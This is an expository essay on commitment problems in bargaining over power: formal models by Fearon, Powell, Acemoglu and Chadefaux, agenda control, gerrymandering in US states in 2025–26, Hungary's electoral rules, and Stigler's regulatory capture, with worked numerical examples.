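Two crews that each spend half a year's catch fighting over the quota rule could do better by sharing control of it, or by one selling control to the other. By the value formula, control is worth about 5R to a crew that expects to keep it each year with probability 0.99, but only 0.57R to one that puts the probability at 0.5. Both should gain if the second crew sells control to the first for 2R.

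Payment makes it hard to sell control of the quota rule. 2R is two years' catch from the whole bay, so the buyer will probably have to pay in instalments, out of the fish that the rule allots. Once the buyer writes the rule, it can stop paying. If the buyer pays in full first, the seller can take the payment and keep control. Company founders routinely sell control because a court will enforce the contract. But no court has authority over a sovereign state, and a legislature can often change the law that its courts apply.

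Rivals struggle to share or trade control of rules because of a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot guarantee that it will keep to the deal later. Deals over authority are especially prone to this problem because whoever gains some authority can use it to demand more.

### Bargaining over a source of power

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states dividing territory. Territory is useful in itself and also helps its owner win wars, so each settlement changes how strong the two sides will be when they next negotiate. He suggests that political parties face the same problem when they bargain over an electoral system, because the system they choose affects how many seats each will hold when they bargain again.

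Two crews in the bay, North and South, represent the states. Let x be North's current share of the bay. Each year North demands a new share, y, and South either accepts it or fights. If South accepts, both crews fish their shares for a year and then bargain again. If South fights, the winner takes the whole bay forever, and each crew suffers a loss c from the fighting. North wins with probability p(x), which depends on the share it held before its latest demand because it has not yet had time to turn new gains into strength.

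South therefore has to choose between fighting now and accepting a smaller share, which will leave it with worse odds next year. North raises its demand until South is indifferent between the two:

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ·[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is the value to South of fighting now, which is its chance of winning the bay forever minus the cost of fighting. The right side is the value of fishing the smaller share for one year, plus the discounted value of being in the same position a year later. The square brackets contain next year's fighting value because South expects North to leave it indifferent between fighting and not fighting again.

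Suppose each crew's chance of winning equals its share of the bay, so that p(x) = x. The condition then simplifies to y = x + c(1 − δ)². If fighting would lose each crew the equivalent of two years' catch from the whole bay, and δ is 0.95, North gains 0.005 of the bay, or half a tonne, every year. South never resists because each loss is too small to justify a fight.

If fish had no effect on strength, North could demand c(1 − δ), or 10 tonnes, in the first year, and the division would then stay at 60 to 40. South concedes much less at a time in the original case because it knows that each concession will weaken it. This only slows North's gains, which reach 60 tonnes after 20 years and 90 after 80. By then, South's one-in-ten chance of winning the bay is worth only what a fight would cost, so it may as well give up the rest.

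### When small gains snowball

The outcome depends mainly on how strongly a crew's holdings affect its power. The table uses the same costs and discount factor as before, along with the assumption that crews with equal shares are equally likely to win a fight.

| Effect of 10 extra tonnes on North's chance of winning | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | North has 70 tonnes and South 30, from almost any starting point |
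| 10 percentage points | North gains half a tonne a year until South gives up |
| 15 percentage points | South is eliminated if North starts above 30 tonnes; North falls to 10 if it starts below 30 |

In the top row, South stops conceding at 30 tonnes because it still has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight. That chance is worth eight years' catch, or six after subtracting the losses from fighting, which is the same as the value of 30 tonnes a year forever. Concessions have reduced South's income faster than its strength, so it now has more reason to resist. In the bottom row, each concession weakens South so much that it must soon make a larger one. North can be the victim too, although it makes all the offers. It keeps 10 tonnes only because South would lose as much by taking them as they are worth.

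Fearon shows that the contrast between the top and bottom rows holds even if one side doesn't make every offer. When fighting costs are low enough, it holds for any bargaining procedure that lets either side fight instead of accepting a deal, as long as the crews stay at peace and the division keeps moving in one direction. In the middle row, however, the outcome depends entirely on which side has the right to make offers, and if South had it, South would slowly take the bay.

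The crews do not fight in any of these cases. As long as p(x) is continuous, meaning that a slightly larger share makes North only slightly stronger, North can always find a demand small enough for South to accept. North prefers this to fighting, because a fight wastes resources it could otherwise take. So being unable to make binding promises does not by itself cause a fight, though it can still lead the weaker side to lose everything.

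### Majorities and other jumps

Peace can fail if a concession would suddenly shift power between rivals. In Fearon's example, a river separates two states, and a foothold on the far bank may let an army overrun the rest of the country. If the state that wants more land cannot credibly promise to stop at the foothold, its neighbour may prefer to fight rather than give up any land.

Majority thresholds and single offices plausibly create similar jumps, although this is an inference from the model and not one of its results. A party with 51 percent of the votes has barely more than a party with 49 percent, but it can pass laws alone. The jump is even sharper for a presidency, because the office cannot be divided.

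Suppose the harbour meeting gives each crew votes in proportion to its catch, and North and South now have equal catches and votes. North has bigger boats and would win a fight with probability 0.65. Fighting is therefore worth 0.65 × 20 − 2 = 11 years' catch to North, more than the 10 it would get from keeping half the bay forever. Fighting is worth 5 to South. A split of 57 tonnes for North and 43 for South would give North 11.4 and South 8.6, so both would do better than by fighting.

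But 57 tonnes would also give North a majority of the votes. It could then write the rules, direct the harbour police, and win any later fight with probability 0.95. Fighting would then be worth 17 to North, out of the bay's total value of 20, so North cannot credibly promise to leave South more than 3. Even if North added this year's entire catch, South would get only 1 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.85, less than the 5 it can expect from fighting now. South therefore refuses, and the two crews waste a total of four years' catch by fighting.

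Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining is sure to break down if one side's power is about to grow by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the value to North of fighting would rise from 11 to 17, or to 16.15 after discounting for the year's delay. That increase of 5.15 is more than the four years' catch the crews would save by not fighting. A slower shift would leave room for a deal. Powell finds the same condition in models of coups, democratic transitions and civil wars, and in a model of politicians who restrict an agency so that their successors cannot redirect it.

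The size of the jump matters more than the original model suggests. In that model, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell traces part of this result to the assumption that a war causes a fixed loss, which is trivial compared with an endless stream of future benefits. If a war instead permanently destroys a fifth of what the states are dividing, and the state making the offers is the one growing weaker, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points is sure to cause fighting. (The threshold is the fraction destroyed divided by the fraction left.) The state making the offers keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war, which offsets some of its losses. If the state growing stronger makes the offers, even a small jump can lead to war. Winning a bare majority probably produces a jump above the threshold in a legislature where the winner decides everything,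 but perhaps not where committees, courts and a second chamber limit what a majority can do.

Rivals for a single office could draw lots with the same odds as a fight and avoid the damage of fighting. Powell therefore argues that being unable to divide the office does not by itself explain why they fight. The obstacle is getting the loser to accept the result, as with the coin toss that could replace a spending contest.

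#### Costly wars that keep leaders in office

Leaders may also accept heavy losses for their country to keep control of it. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy a tenth of its value. One country has a 70 percent chance of winning, so it can expect 63 from a war. Its neighbour can expect 27 and would therefore concede up to 73 to avoid one. If the first country were unified, it would accept the 73 rather than fight.

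In Powell's model, however, the country has two factions, and the one in office decides whether to fight. Suppose whichever faction holds office keeps 80 percent of the country's income. The ruling faction has an even chance of staying in office if it accepts the deal, but an 80 percent chance if it fights and wins. The deal is then worth 36.5 to it on average, and war about 42.8, so it chooses war even though fighting leaves the country as a whole 10 worse off on average. The rival faction would pay the rulers to accept the deal, but it cannot commit to keep paying once it takes office. If both factions always received equal shares, holding office would bring no extra income and the motive for war would disappear.

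#### Ignorance as a rival explanation

Bargaining can also fail because each side misjudges the other's strength or determination. This explanation works best early in a conflict, since both sides learn from fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually knew one another's abilities well.

Powell points out that people sometimes fight because they have learned more, though he accepts that ignorance also matters. In 1938 a senior British official still thought Hitler's ambitions might be limited. By August 1939 the foreign secretary could see no way of accommodating him. Britain had become more confident about what Hitler wanted and less willing to make a deal. The case doesn't fit the models neatly, because Hitler himself still hoped that Britain would back down, but better information would not necessarily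 have produced a peaceful agreement.

### A reform that everyone wants

A commitment problem can also preserve a bad arrangement without a fight. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) studies societies in which changing institutions also changes who can make the next change. For example, an elite that rules an absolute monarchy could share power with a middle class. The yearly payoffs below are illustrative.

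| | Absolutism | Constitutional monarchy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle class | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Both groups prefer constitutional monarchy to absolutism. But it would give the middle class enough power to choose the next constitution, and the middle class would choose democracy. The elite therefore expects 8 for one year and 2 in every later year. Under absolutism it gets 5 every year. It should reform only if

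8 + 2δ/(1 − δ) > 5/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 8 − 6δ > 5, so the elite reforms only if its discount factor δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.4, it values reform at about 9.3 and absolutism at 8.3, so it reforms. At δ = 0.9, it values reform at 26 and absolutism at 50, so it refuses.

Patience prevents cooperation here, although it usually helps by making people care more about keeping a good relationship. It blocks a move to constitutional monarchy that would double the two groups' combined income from 6 to 12. The elite would adopt constitutional monarchy at once if it expected the system to last. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude more generally that an arrangement can survive because the alternatives people prefer to it are unstable.

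The elite might try to pay the middle class not to push for democracy. Democracy gives the middle class 2 more a year than constitutional monarchy, so a yearly payment of 2.5 would persuade it to accept constitutional monarchy. The elite would keep 5.5, still more than it gets under absolutism. But once in power, the middle class could ask for more, because the elite would pay almost 6 a year to avoid democracy. A patient elite gains from the reform only if it expects to pay less than about 3. The deal therefore depends on how hard the elite expects the middle class to bargain once it has the power to impose democracy.

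Slowing further change would also help. Suppose a supermajority clause or other obstacle leaves only a small chance each year that constitutional monarchy will give way to democracy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the elite gains from the reform if that chance is below one in nine. The elite must believe that the middle class cannot easily repeal the clause, though the clause does not have to last forever.

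### Bargaining over power itself

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) objects to most work on commitment problems by arguing that parties who foresee that a shift in power will ruin a good deal could make the shift part of the deal. A state that expects to become stronger can give up some of its future strength now, for example by cancelling a weapons programme or moving its troops back from a border, so that it is less able to break its promise later.

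Chadefaux models two states that bargain twice. Each offer proposes a split of the territory and of the military resources that will determine the odds of victory in the next round. The states never fight if they can transfer those resources freely and the resources have no other use, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

The crews in the bay could use this solution. North could take 57 tonnes but agree that only the first 50 carry votes, much as some companies issue shares without voting rights. The votes would remain evenly split, so North could not add votes for the other 7 tonnes without South's consent. North would get more than it could expect from a fight, and South would no longer need to fear a North majority.

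#### Treaties that limited strength

Governments have often made agreements of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The United States had been building a navy that would soon overtake Britain's, and the agreement involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority could fine members that broke the rules but could not physically force them to obey. Chadefaux thinks it still helped, because it would have given early warning that a member was rearming.

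He also sees the idea in domestic politics. Rulers have created parliaments or extended the vote to give weaker groups a say in later decisions, and governments have handed monetary policy to independent central banks to keep themselves from breaking their promises about inflation.

Rivals may reach such a bargain by taking from a third party. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, which feared for its eastern border. Russia looked for a way to compensate Austria, and they settled on land from Poland, which was too weak to stop them. Russia, Austria and Prussia partitioned Poland in 1772 and avoided a war with one another.

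These cases show that states bargain over their strength, but not how often such bargains prevent wars. France ordered its troops 10 kilometres back from the German border on 30 July 1914, but war began within days. Japan signed the Washington treaty and was at war with the United States and Britain 19 years later. Chadefaux argues that most restraint is invisible, because governments avoid building weapons that would alarm their neighbours and so never have to negotiate over them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since an absence of treaties could mean either unseen restraint or none.

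#### When power is hard to give away

Rivals cannot transfer some sources of power, such as an army's experience and morale or a party's skill at drafting laws. Chadefaux considers this a modest problem in war, because morale without weapons wins little, and a state can offset an advantage in morale by giving up more weapons. The argument is weaker for rule-making, where expertise may be most of what a group has. Sources of power that cannot be divided cause more trouble. A first nuclear weapon or a deciding vote may be too much for one side to give up, yet also the smallest concession that would satisfy the other.

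A more basic difficulty arises when the benefits people want also give them power. A state can scrap warships without becoming poorer, but it cannot easily give up economic growth. Political authority is often both a benefit and a source of power. Constitutional monarchy benefits the middle class partly by protecting it from the king, but a parliament too weak to bring about democracy may also be too weak to protect anyone's property. Limiting parliament's power to reassure the elite could therefore make the reform less valuable to the middle class.

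Fearon's crews avoided fighting even though fish gave them strength. But Chadefaux shows that this result depends on both sides caring equally about the future. If South is quickly gaining strength and North is declining, North will want a large share now to make up for later losses. A patient South can agree, because it expects to recover the fish when it is stronger. If South cares only about this season, it will refuse, and North may fight while it still can. Chadefaux suggests that a rising democracy and a declining autocracy may be the most dangerous pair, since elected leaders tend to be less patient. He concedes that it is hard to observe how much leaders value the future, so this remains a guess.

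*Negotiating Power* (Chadefaux, 2009) reports a related result, that war can be worthwhile only if the capabilities a state wins bring increasing returns, with each gain strengthening it more than the last. A group approaching a majority is in that position, because the vote that takes it past one half is worth far more than the votes before it.

The presence of other rivals can also prevent a deal. If South gives up strength to reassure North, it becomes weaker against every other crew in the bay. Chadefaux finds that two sides may then fight even though they could bargain over power, because the concession would leave one of them too weak against others. His three-player model leaves out alliances, which might change the result. Still, a party in a coalition government faces a similar difficulty, because if it gives up a ministry to satisfy one partner, it will have less to bargain with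 when the others make demands.

Finally, the people who make a deal may not be able to make their own side keep it. In 1930, the government of Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, signed a further naval agreement in London. Nationalists and army officers regarded it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even a leader who survives such opposition cannot guarantee what a successor will do, so a rival deciding whether to share authority has to judge both the current leader and whoever might take office next.

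## Controlling constitutions, agendas and electoral rules

Rivals who cannot agree to share authority usually keep competing for it within existing institutions. A group can choose which proposals come to a vote, decide who votes and how votes turn into seats, pick the judges who interpret the rules, or make the rules hard to amend. Any of these can give the group more power than it would otherwise get from its number of supporters.

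### The order of votes

Suppose three members of the harbour committee have money for one project. A ranks a pier first, then an ice house, then a patrol boat. B ranks the ice house first, then the boat, then the pier. C ranks the boat first, then the pier, then the ice house. Two of the three prefer the pier to the ice house, two prefer the ice house to the boat, and two prefer the boat to the pier. The chair puts two projects to a vote and then sets the winner against the remaining one.

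| First vote | Second vote | Result if members vote for the project they prefer each time | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier or ice house | Winner or boat | Boat | Ice house |
| Ice house or boat | Winner or pier | Pier | Boat |
| Pier or boat | Winner or ice house | Ice house | Pier |

If members don't look ahead, the project that enters last always wins. If they do, then in the first row A foresees that the pier would lose to the boat, so A votes for the ice house instead. The chair must then choose a different order, but can still get any of the three projects.

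Richard McKelvey's 1976 theorem covers proposals that differ along at least two dimensions, such as the size of a quota and the length of a season, and voters who prefer whichever proposal is closer to their own ideal. If every proposal loses to some other proposal by a majority, then a finite chain of majority votes leads from any proposal to any other. A chair who chooses the sequence of votes can therefore reach any outcome, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

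Quota votes have the same weakness. The earlier sequence of votes in the bay took A to 70 tonnes, with 15 each for B and C. Two more majority votes can give A almost the whole catch. A first proposes 85 for A, 8 for D and 7 for E, which those three prefer. A then proposes 98 for A and one each for B and C, who by then have nothing. But B and C would refuse the earlier steps if they saw where the sequence was heading. McKelvey's theorem assumes that voters do not look ahead and that only one participant can make proposals.

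### One offer, take it or leave it

McKelvey's chains do not exist when proposals differ along only one dimension and each voter prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal point. The median voter's ideal point then defeats every alternative. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that agenda control is still valuable in this case.

Suppose voters must choose a budget between 0 and 10. The median voter wants 5. A setter, who wants 10, makes a single proposal that nobody can amend, and if a majority rejects it, the status quo remains. With a status quo of 2, the median voter is 3 away from her ideal and will accept anything up to 8, so the setter proposes 8 and it passes. With a status quo of 0, she is 5 away and will accept 10, the budget the setter wants.

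For any status quo q between 0 and 5, the setter can pass 10 − q. Voters who could amend the proposal would bring it to 5, so the ban on amendments gains the setter 3 points when q is 2 and 5 points when q is 0. The setter also benefits from anything that makes rejection worse for voters. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind school boards in Oregon, where voters could only accept or reject a proposed budget. If they rejected it, the district got an amount set by an old formula, which could be too little to keep the schools open.

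If the status quo is already 7, the setter cannot improve on it, because the median voter opposes any move towards 10. The setter's best choice is to keep the subject off the agenda, since a bill that members could amend would end up at 5. Bill Ferguson, the Democratic president of Maryland's Senate, used this blocking power against his own party's governor, Wes Moore, who wanted a congressional map that targeted the state's only Republican seat. Ferguson prevented a vote before the legislature adjourned, according to Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?*

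### How legislative structure restores stability

Shepsle and Weingast reply to results like McKelvey's largely by pointing to committees. Each committee usually deals with one subject, which can turn an unstable choice along two dimensions into two stable choices, each on a single dimension.

Suppose the harbour committee must set a quota and a season, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A wants a quota of 2 and a season of 8, B wants 5 and 3, and C wants 9 and 5. One subcommittee may propose changes only to the quota, and another only to the season. The median is 5 on both scales, so the votes settle at 5 and 5, and no change to either number alone can win a majority. A and C would both prefer 5.5 and 6.5, which is closer to what each wants, but no subcommittee may propose changing both numbers together. Shepsle and Weingast called this kind of result a structure-induced equilibrium, because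 it is stable only while the rules about proposals last.

Riker objected that members would fight over the legislature's structure. Shepsle and Weingast replied in 1981, in part, that leaders may punish members who challenge them and fail. Some of the stability therefore comes from the power of those already in control, who also decide which subjects go to which committee.

### Drawing the districts

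Electoral rules determine who gets into the legislature. A party that gerrymanders, or draws district boundaries to its own advantage, has to choose between more seats and safer ones. Suppose it has 52 percent of the voters in a state with five equal districts. One map lets it win all five by 52 to 48. Another lets it win four by 60 to 40 and lose the fifth by 20 to 80. If 3 percent of voters in every district then switch to the other party, it loses all five seats under the first map but still wins four under the second.

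The value of a map therefore depends on how people vote, and a simple count of seats before and after a redraw mixes the two. Applying the new votes to the old map separates them:

Map effect = seats won under the new map − seats the same votes would have won under the old map

Vote effect = seats the new votes would have won under the old map − seats won at the last election

American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In July 2025 President Donald Trump urged Republican states to do it early. Texas adopted a map meant to raise the Republicans from 25 of its 38 seats to as many as 30. California's Democrats responded with a map meant to flip five Republican seats. Voters approved it that November by 64 to 36 percent, and it replaced a map drawn by a bipartisan commission.

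Republicans eventually redrew the maps of seven states to target 15 Democratic seats, according to *How the midterms will determine the next phase of the redistricting wars* (Wolf, 2026). A Utah court also imposed a map that gave the Democrats one seat. If every map had worked as designed, the Republicans would have gained nine seats overall. *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (Axios, 2026) found that the Democrats needed to beat their 2024 presidential margins by 3.1 points to win the House before the redraws, and that by June 2026 they needed to beat them by nearly 5.

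In November 2026 the Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, and many people concluded that the Republican maps had backfired. In *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, Trende (2026) tested this by calculating how far a typical district in each state had swung since the 2024 presidential election and applying that swing to the old districts. The table uses his provisional figures from 9 November, and the Texas estimate counts the seats he thought would have changed hands.

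| State | Republican seats in 2024 | Republican seats in 2026 | 2026 votes on the old map | Map effect for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 25 | 24 | About 23 | About +1 |
| North Carolina | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| California | 9 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 0 or −1 |
| Utah | 4 | 3 | As few as 1 | Up to +2 |

In Texas, Republicans won one of the five seats they had targeted and lost two they already held, though they would probably have lost those two on the old map as well. Their share of the state's House vote fell from 58 percent to 47, but they still won 63 percent of the seats, mostly because the old map already favoured them. In Utah, the court had packed Democratic voters into one district in Salt Lake City, which made the other three safer for Republicans in a very bad year for the party.

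Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, also found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The redraws helped them in Texas and Florida, but North Carolina's may have lost them seats. Both analyses rely on guesses about what would have happened under maps that weren't used. Different boundaries might have attracted different candidates, and Trende notes that a court ruling on minority voting rights may have raised Black turnout. California probably wouldn't have redrawn its map if Texas hadn't redrawn its own, so the full effect of the Texas map includes California's response.

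The mapmakers' gains were small partly because 2024 had been an unusually good year for Republicans. Birenbaum (2026) reports in *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short* that the man who drew the Texas map said the targeted seats were meant to be "winnable under the right circumstances". By the 2024 presidential vote alone, the redraw cut the number of competitive districts in Texas from two to zero. Rodden used longer-term averages in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* and found that the redraw had doubled the number to four.

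A few extra seats did not affect control of the House, because the Democrats won at least 39 more than they needed. The same number of seats could decide a closer election, and the maps might still be in force when one happens. But Stanton (2026), in *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami*, names Maryland, Mississippi, New York and Wisconsin as states that could redraw their maps before 2028. If parties redraw whenever they win a state, each map will last less time and be worth less to the party that drew it.

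### Who interprets the rules

North Carolina's Supreme Court struck down the legislature's congressional map in 2022 and imposed one drawn by court-appointed experts. In that year's election, each party won seven seats. The election also gave Republicans a majority on the court, which ruled in 2023 that judges could not review partisan gerrymanders. The legislature drew another map, and in 2024 Republicans won ten of the 14 seats in a state that Trump carried by about three points. Most of the three-seat gain probably came from the new map, which the legislature could not have used if the court's majority had not changed.

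Courts can also stop a party from using a map it drew. Missouri used a new Republican congressional map in its August 2026 primary, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that it could not be used again unless voters approved it in a referendum. The US Supreme Court upheld that ruling, so Missouri went back to its 2024 map for the November election (ABC News, *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections*, 2026).

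A single ruling by the highest court can affect many legislatures at once. The US Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* weakened the protection that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave to districts with large minority populations. Several Southern states then redrew their maps. Control of a court can therefore bring influence over elections in many states, although judges may not do what the people who appointed them expect.

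### Hungary after 2010

Hungary's governing party used all of these methods except the agenda tricks, which it had little need for. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its small ally won 53 percent of the party-list vote and 263 of 386 seats. This majority of more than two thirds let them replace the constitution without anyone else's consent. They adopted a new one in April 2011, and it took effect in January 2012.

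Hungary's new electoral law of December 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats and raised the proportion elected in single-member districts from 46 to 53 percent. It abolished the second round of voting, which had let opposition parties unite behind one candidate after seeing the first-round results. Votes for losing district candidates already counted again towards their party's list, and the new law added the winner's surplus votes. If a candidate wins by 20,000 to 15,000, the 4,999 votes she did not need now also count towards her party's list. Parliament also gave the vote to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, and about 95 percent of the postal votes went to Fidesz in 2014.

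From 2010 Fidesz's governing majority could nominate Constitutional Court judges alone, and in 2011 it increased their number from 11 to 15. It also restricted the court's power to review tax and budget laws. András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, had criticised the judicial reforms, and Fidesz ended his term more than three years early by reorganising the Supreme Court. In March 2013 the majority amended the constitution to include several provisions that the Constitutional Court had struck down.

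| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

The effect of the rules is clearest in 2014. Fidesz's vote share fell by almost eight points, but it won exactly the 133 seats it needed for a two-thirds majority. The new practice of counting winners' surplus votes gave it about six of those seats. Without that change, Fidesz could have governed but could not have amended the constitution alone. Some of its remaining advantage had other causes. The old system had also favoured the largest party, and the opposition was split between the left and the far-right Jobbik.

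Between 2022 and 2026, the votes changed far more than the electoral rules. Fidesz's main rule change was to move two districts from Budapest to the surrounding county. Its share of the list vote then fell to 38.6 percent and its seats from 135 to 52. Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 141. If the three parties in parliament had divided the seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109 and Fidesz about 79. Once Fidesz was no longer the largest party, the system it had built gave it about 27 fewer seats than a proportional division would have.

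#### Two kinds of entrenchment

Fidesz had also tried to make its policies hard to reverse. It passed several hundred cardinal laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change, on subjects that included farmland, the central bank and the state audit office. Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments (Molnár 2026, *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*). With 109 seats, Tisza would have taken office without being able to repeal any of these laws. But Fidesz's electoral rules favoured the winner and gave Tisza 141 seats, a two-thirds majority that can change them all.

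Still, Orbán had been in office for 16 years by then. Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) reports that Fidesz governed with two thirds of the seats for 14 years in total. Entrenchment lasted long enough to be extremely valuable, though not for ten governments.

Tisza began to use its own two-thirds majority almost immediately. In June 2026 it limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted years already served, which in practice prevents Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). The limit will also apply to Magyar. Baka, whom Fidesz had removed from the Supreme Court, became the country's president.

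Tisza also plans to reduce the number of cardinal laws and has promised a more proportional electoral law within 18 to 24 months (Mészáros 2026, *Melléthei-Barna Márton szerint másfél-két éven belül elfogadnak egy új választási törvényt*). The law's stated aim is to make two-thirds majorities unlikely. If Tisza keeps the promise, it will give up much of the current system's advantage for the largest party. It will also make its own constitutional amendments harder to repeal, including the limit that keeps Orbán out.

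### When a change of rules changes little

In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) model a landowning elite that responds to losing de jure power by investing more in de facto power, for example through bribery, control of political parties or paramilitary violence.

In their model, the elite and the citizens compete every period. The winner chooses that period's economic institutions, such as whether employers can hold wages below the competitive level, and the next period's political institutions. The elite's power depends on its spending, z. The citizens' power depends partly on luck, and democracy gives them a fixed advantage, η, from votes and the freedom to organise. In a simplified version, the elite's chance of winning depends on z under the old regime and on z − η in democracy.

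The elite keeps spending until one more unit of money adds only one unit to its expected gains. Winning is worth the same to it under either regime, because the winner sets current wages and chooses the next regime. The elite therefore stops at the same chance of winning in both, and to reach it in democracy it must spend exactly η more, the size of the citizens' advantage there. If the elite spent 20 to win 70 percent of the time before democracy, and democracy gives the citizens an advantage worth 15, the elite now spends 35 and still wins 70 percent of the time.

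Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. A change in political institutions leaves the probability of each economic outcome unchanged. Economic institutions can still change from one period to the next because the citizens sometimes win, but the citizens win no more often than before. Giving citizens a larger advantage under democracy can make the elite win more often, because winning lets the elite abolish democracy and avoid the extra spending in future.

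In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite can get what it wants without abolishing democracy. If political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, elections may continue for a long time while economic institutions favour the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a captured democracy. In this version of the model, labour repression is more likely under democracy than under nondemocracy.

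#### The American South

The South after the Civil War is one of their main examples. Slavery ended in 1865, and a constitutional amendment in 1870 barred states from denying the vote because of race. Yet the region kept large plantations and a low-wage, uneducated workforce, and it stayed relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century. Landowners replaced slavery with control over local hiring, laws that made it hard for workers to leave, and intimidation and lynching. They also used their de facto power to take back formal power. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests.

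This evidence fits a captured democracy better than strict invariance, because emancipation did change working life. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that freed people worked between 28 and 37 percent fewer hours per head than under slavery, and many refused to work in gangs. Acemoglu and Robinson treat complete invariance as a special case and expect elites to offset only part of most reforms. The South's poverty may also have had other causes, such as poor schools and wartime destruction, so the survival of plantations is not enough to show how much political power the planters had.

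#### When formal reform works

Formal reform changes outcomes in the model when the elite cannot profitably offset it, for example because the citizens' new advantage is too large. If winning is worth 100 to the elite and it would have to spend 80 for a 70 percent chance, it does better to give up, and democracy can become permanent. Reform also has more effect when the state can limit bribery and private violence, or when new economic institutions are hard to reverse. The elite has less reason to fight if other industries compete for labour, because repression then brings in less money. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that changing voting rules is often not enough, and that reformers also need to restrict the elite's de facto power or reduce what it gains from using it.

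By the 1960s several of these conditions held in the South. Machines were replacing cotton pickers, and millions of Black southerners had moved to northern cities, so cheap plantation labour mattered less to landowners. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests and sent federal officials to register voters where local officials had refused to. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 percent before the Act to about 60 percent in 1967. The Fifteenth Amendment had promised much the same right in 1870, but federal troops had stopped protecting it by 1877.

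## Regulatory capture

Legislatures usually delegate decisions such as setting electricity prices or approving new medicines to agencies, which gives the companies those agencies regulate a reason to influence them. Regulatory capture occurs when the companies' influence causes regulation to serve them at the public's expense.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself, and that the rules work mainly to its benefit. For much of the twentieth century, economists had assumed instead that governments regulated industries to correct market failures such as monopoly. Stigler and Claire Friedland had already found no evidence that regulating electricity companies lowered prices for consumers, according to *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022).

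### Ten firms against 100 million consumers

Suppose a proposed rule would raise the price of a product that ten firms make. Each firm would gain $10 million, and each of 100 million consumers would lose $1.50. The firms would gain $100 million in total and the consumers would lose $150 million, a net loss to society of $50 million. If everyone knew this and voted on the rule, it would fail.

But $1.50, like the few dollars a head that the sugar subsidy cost, is too little to make consumers organise or even read about the rule. A single firm could pay for a $5 million lobbying campaign by itself and still make a net gain of $5 million. A legislator who opposes the firms gets little credit from consumers who have never heard of the rule, and the firms may back a rival at the next election.

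Stigler asked why industries seek rules when they could ask for cash. If the government paid an industry's ten firms $100 million a year, other firms would enter the business to claim a share. Ten newcomers would cut each firm's payment from $10 million to $5 million, which a licensing rule that kept them out would prevent. This would explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler reckoned that the refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but only if they didn't have to share it with new entrants. Control of a rule can therefore be worth more to an industry than the money the rule brings in, because the rule also determines who shares the money.

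Some industries use rules to weaken a competing product. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the states, Stigler found higher weight limits where farms had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The first two suggest that farmers and railways influenced the limits, but a government that only wanted to protect its roads would also allow heavier trucks where roads were better.

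### Why industry rarely gets everything

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory. In his model a regulator wants political support from both firms and consumers, so it gives each side something.

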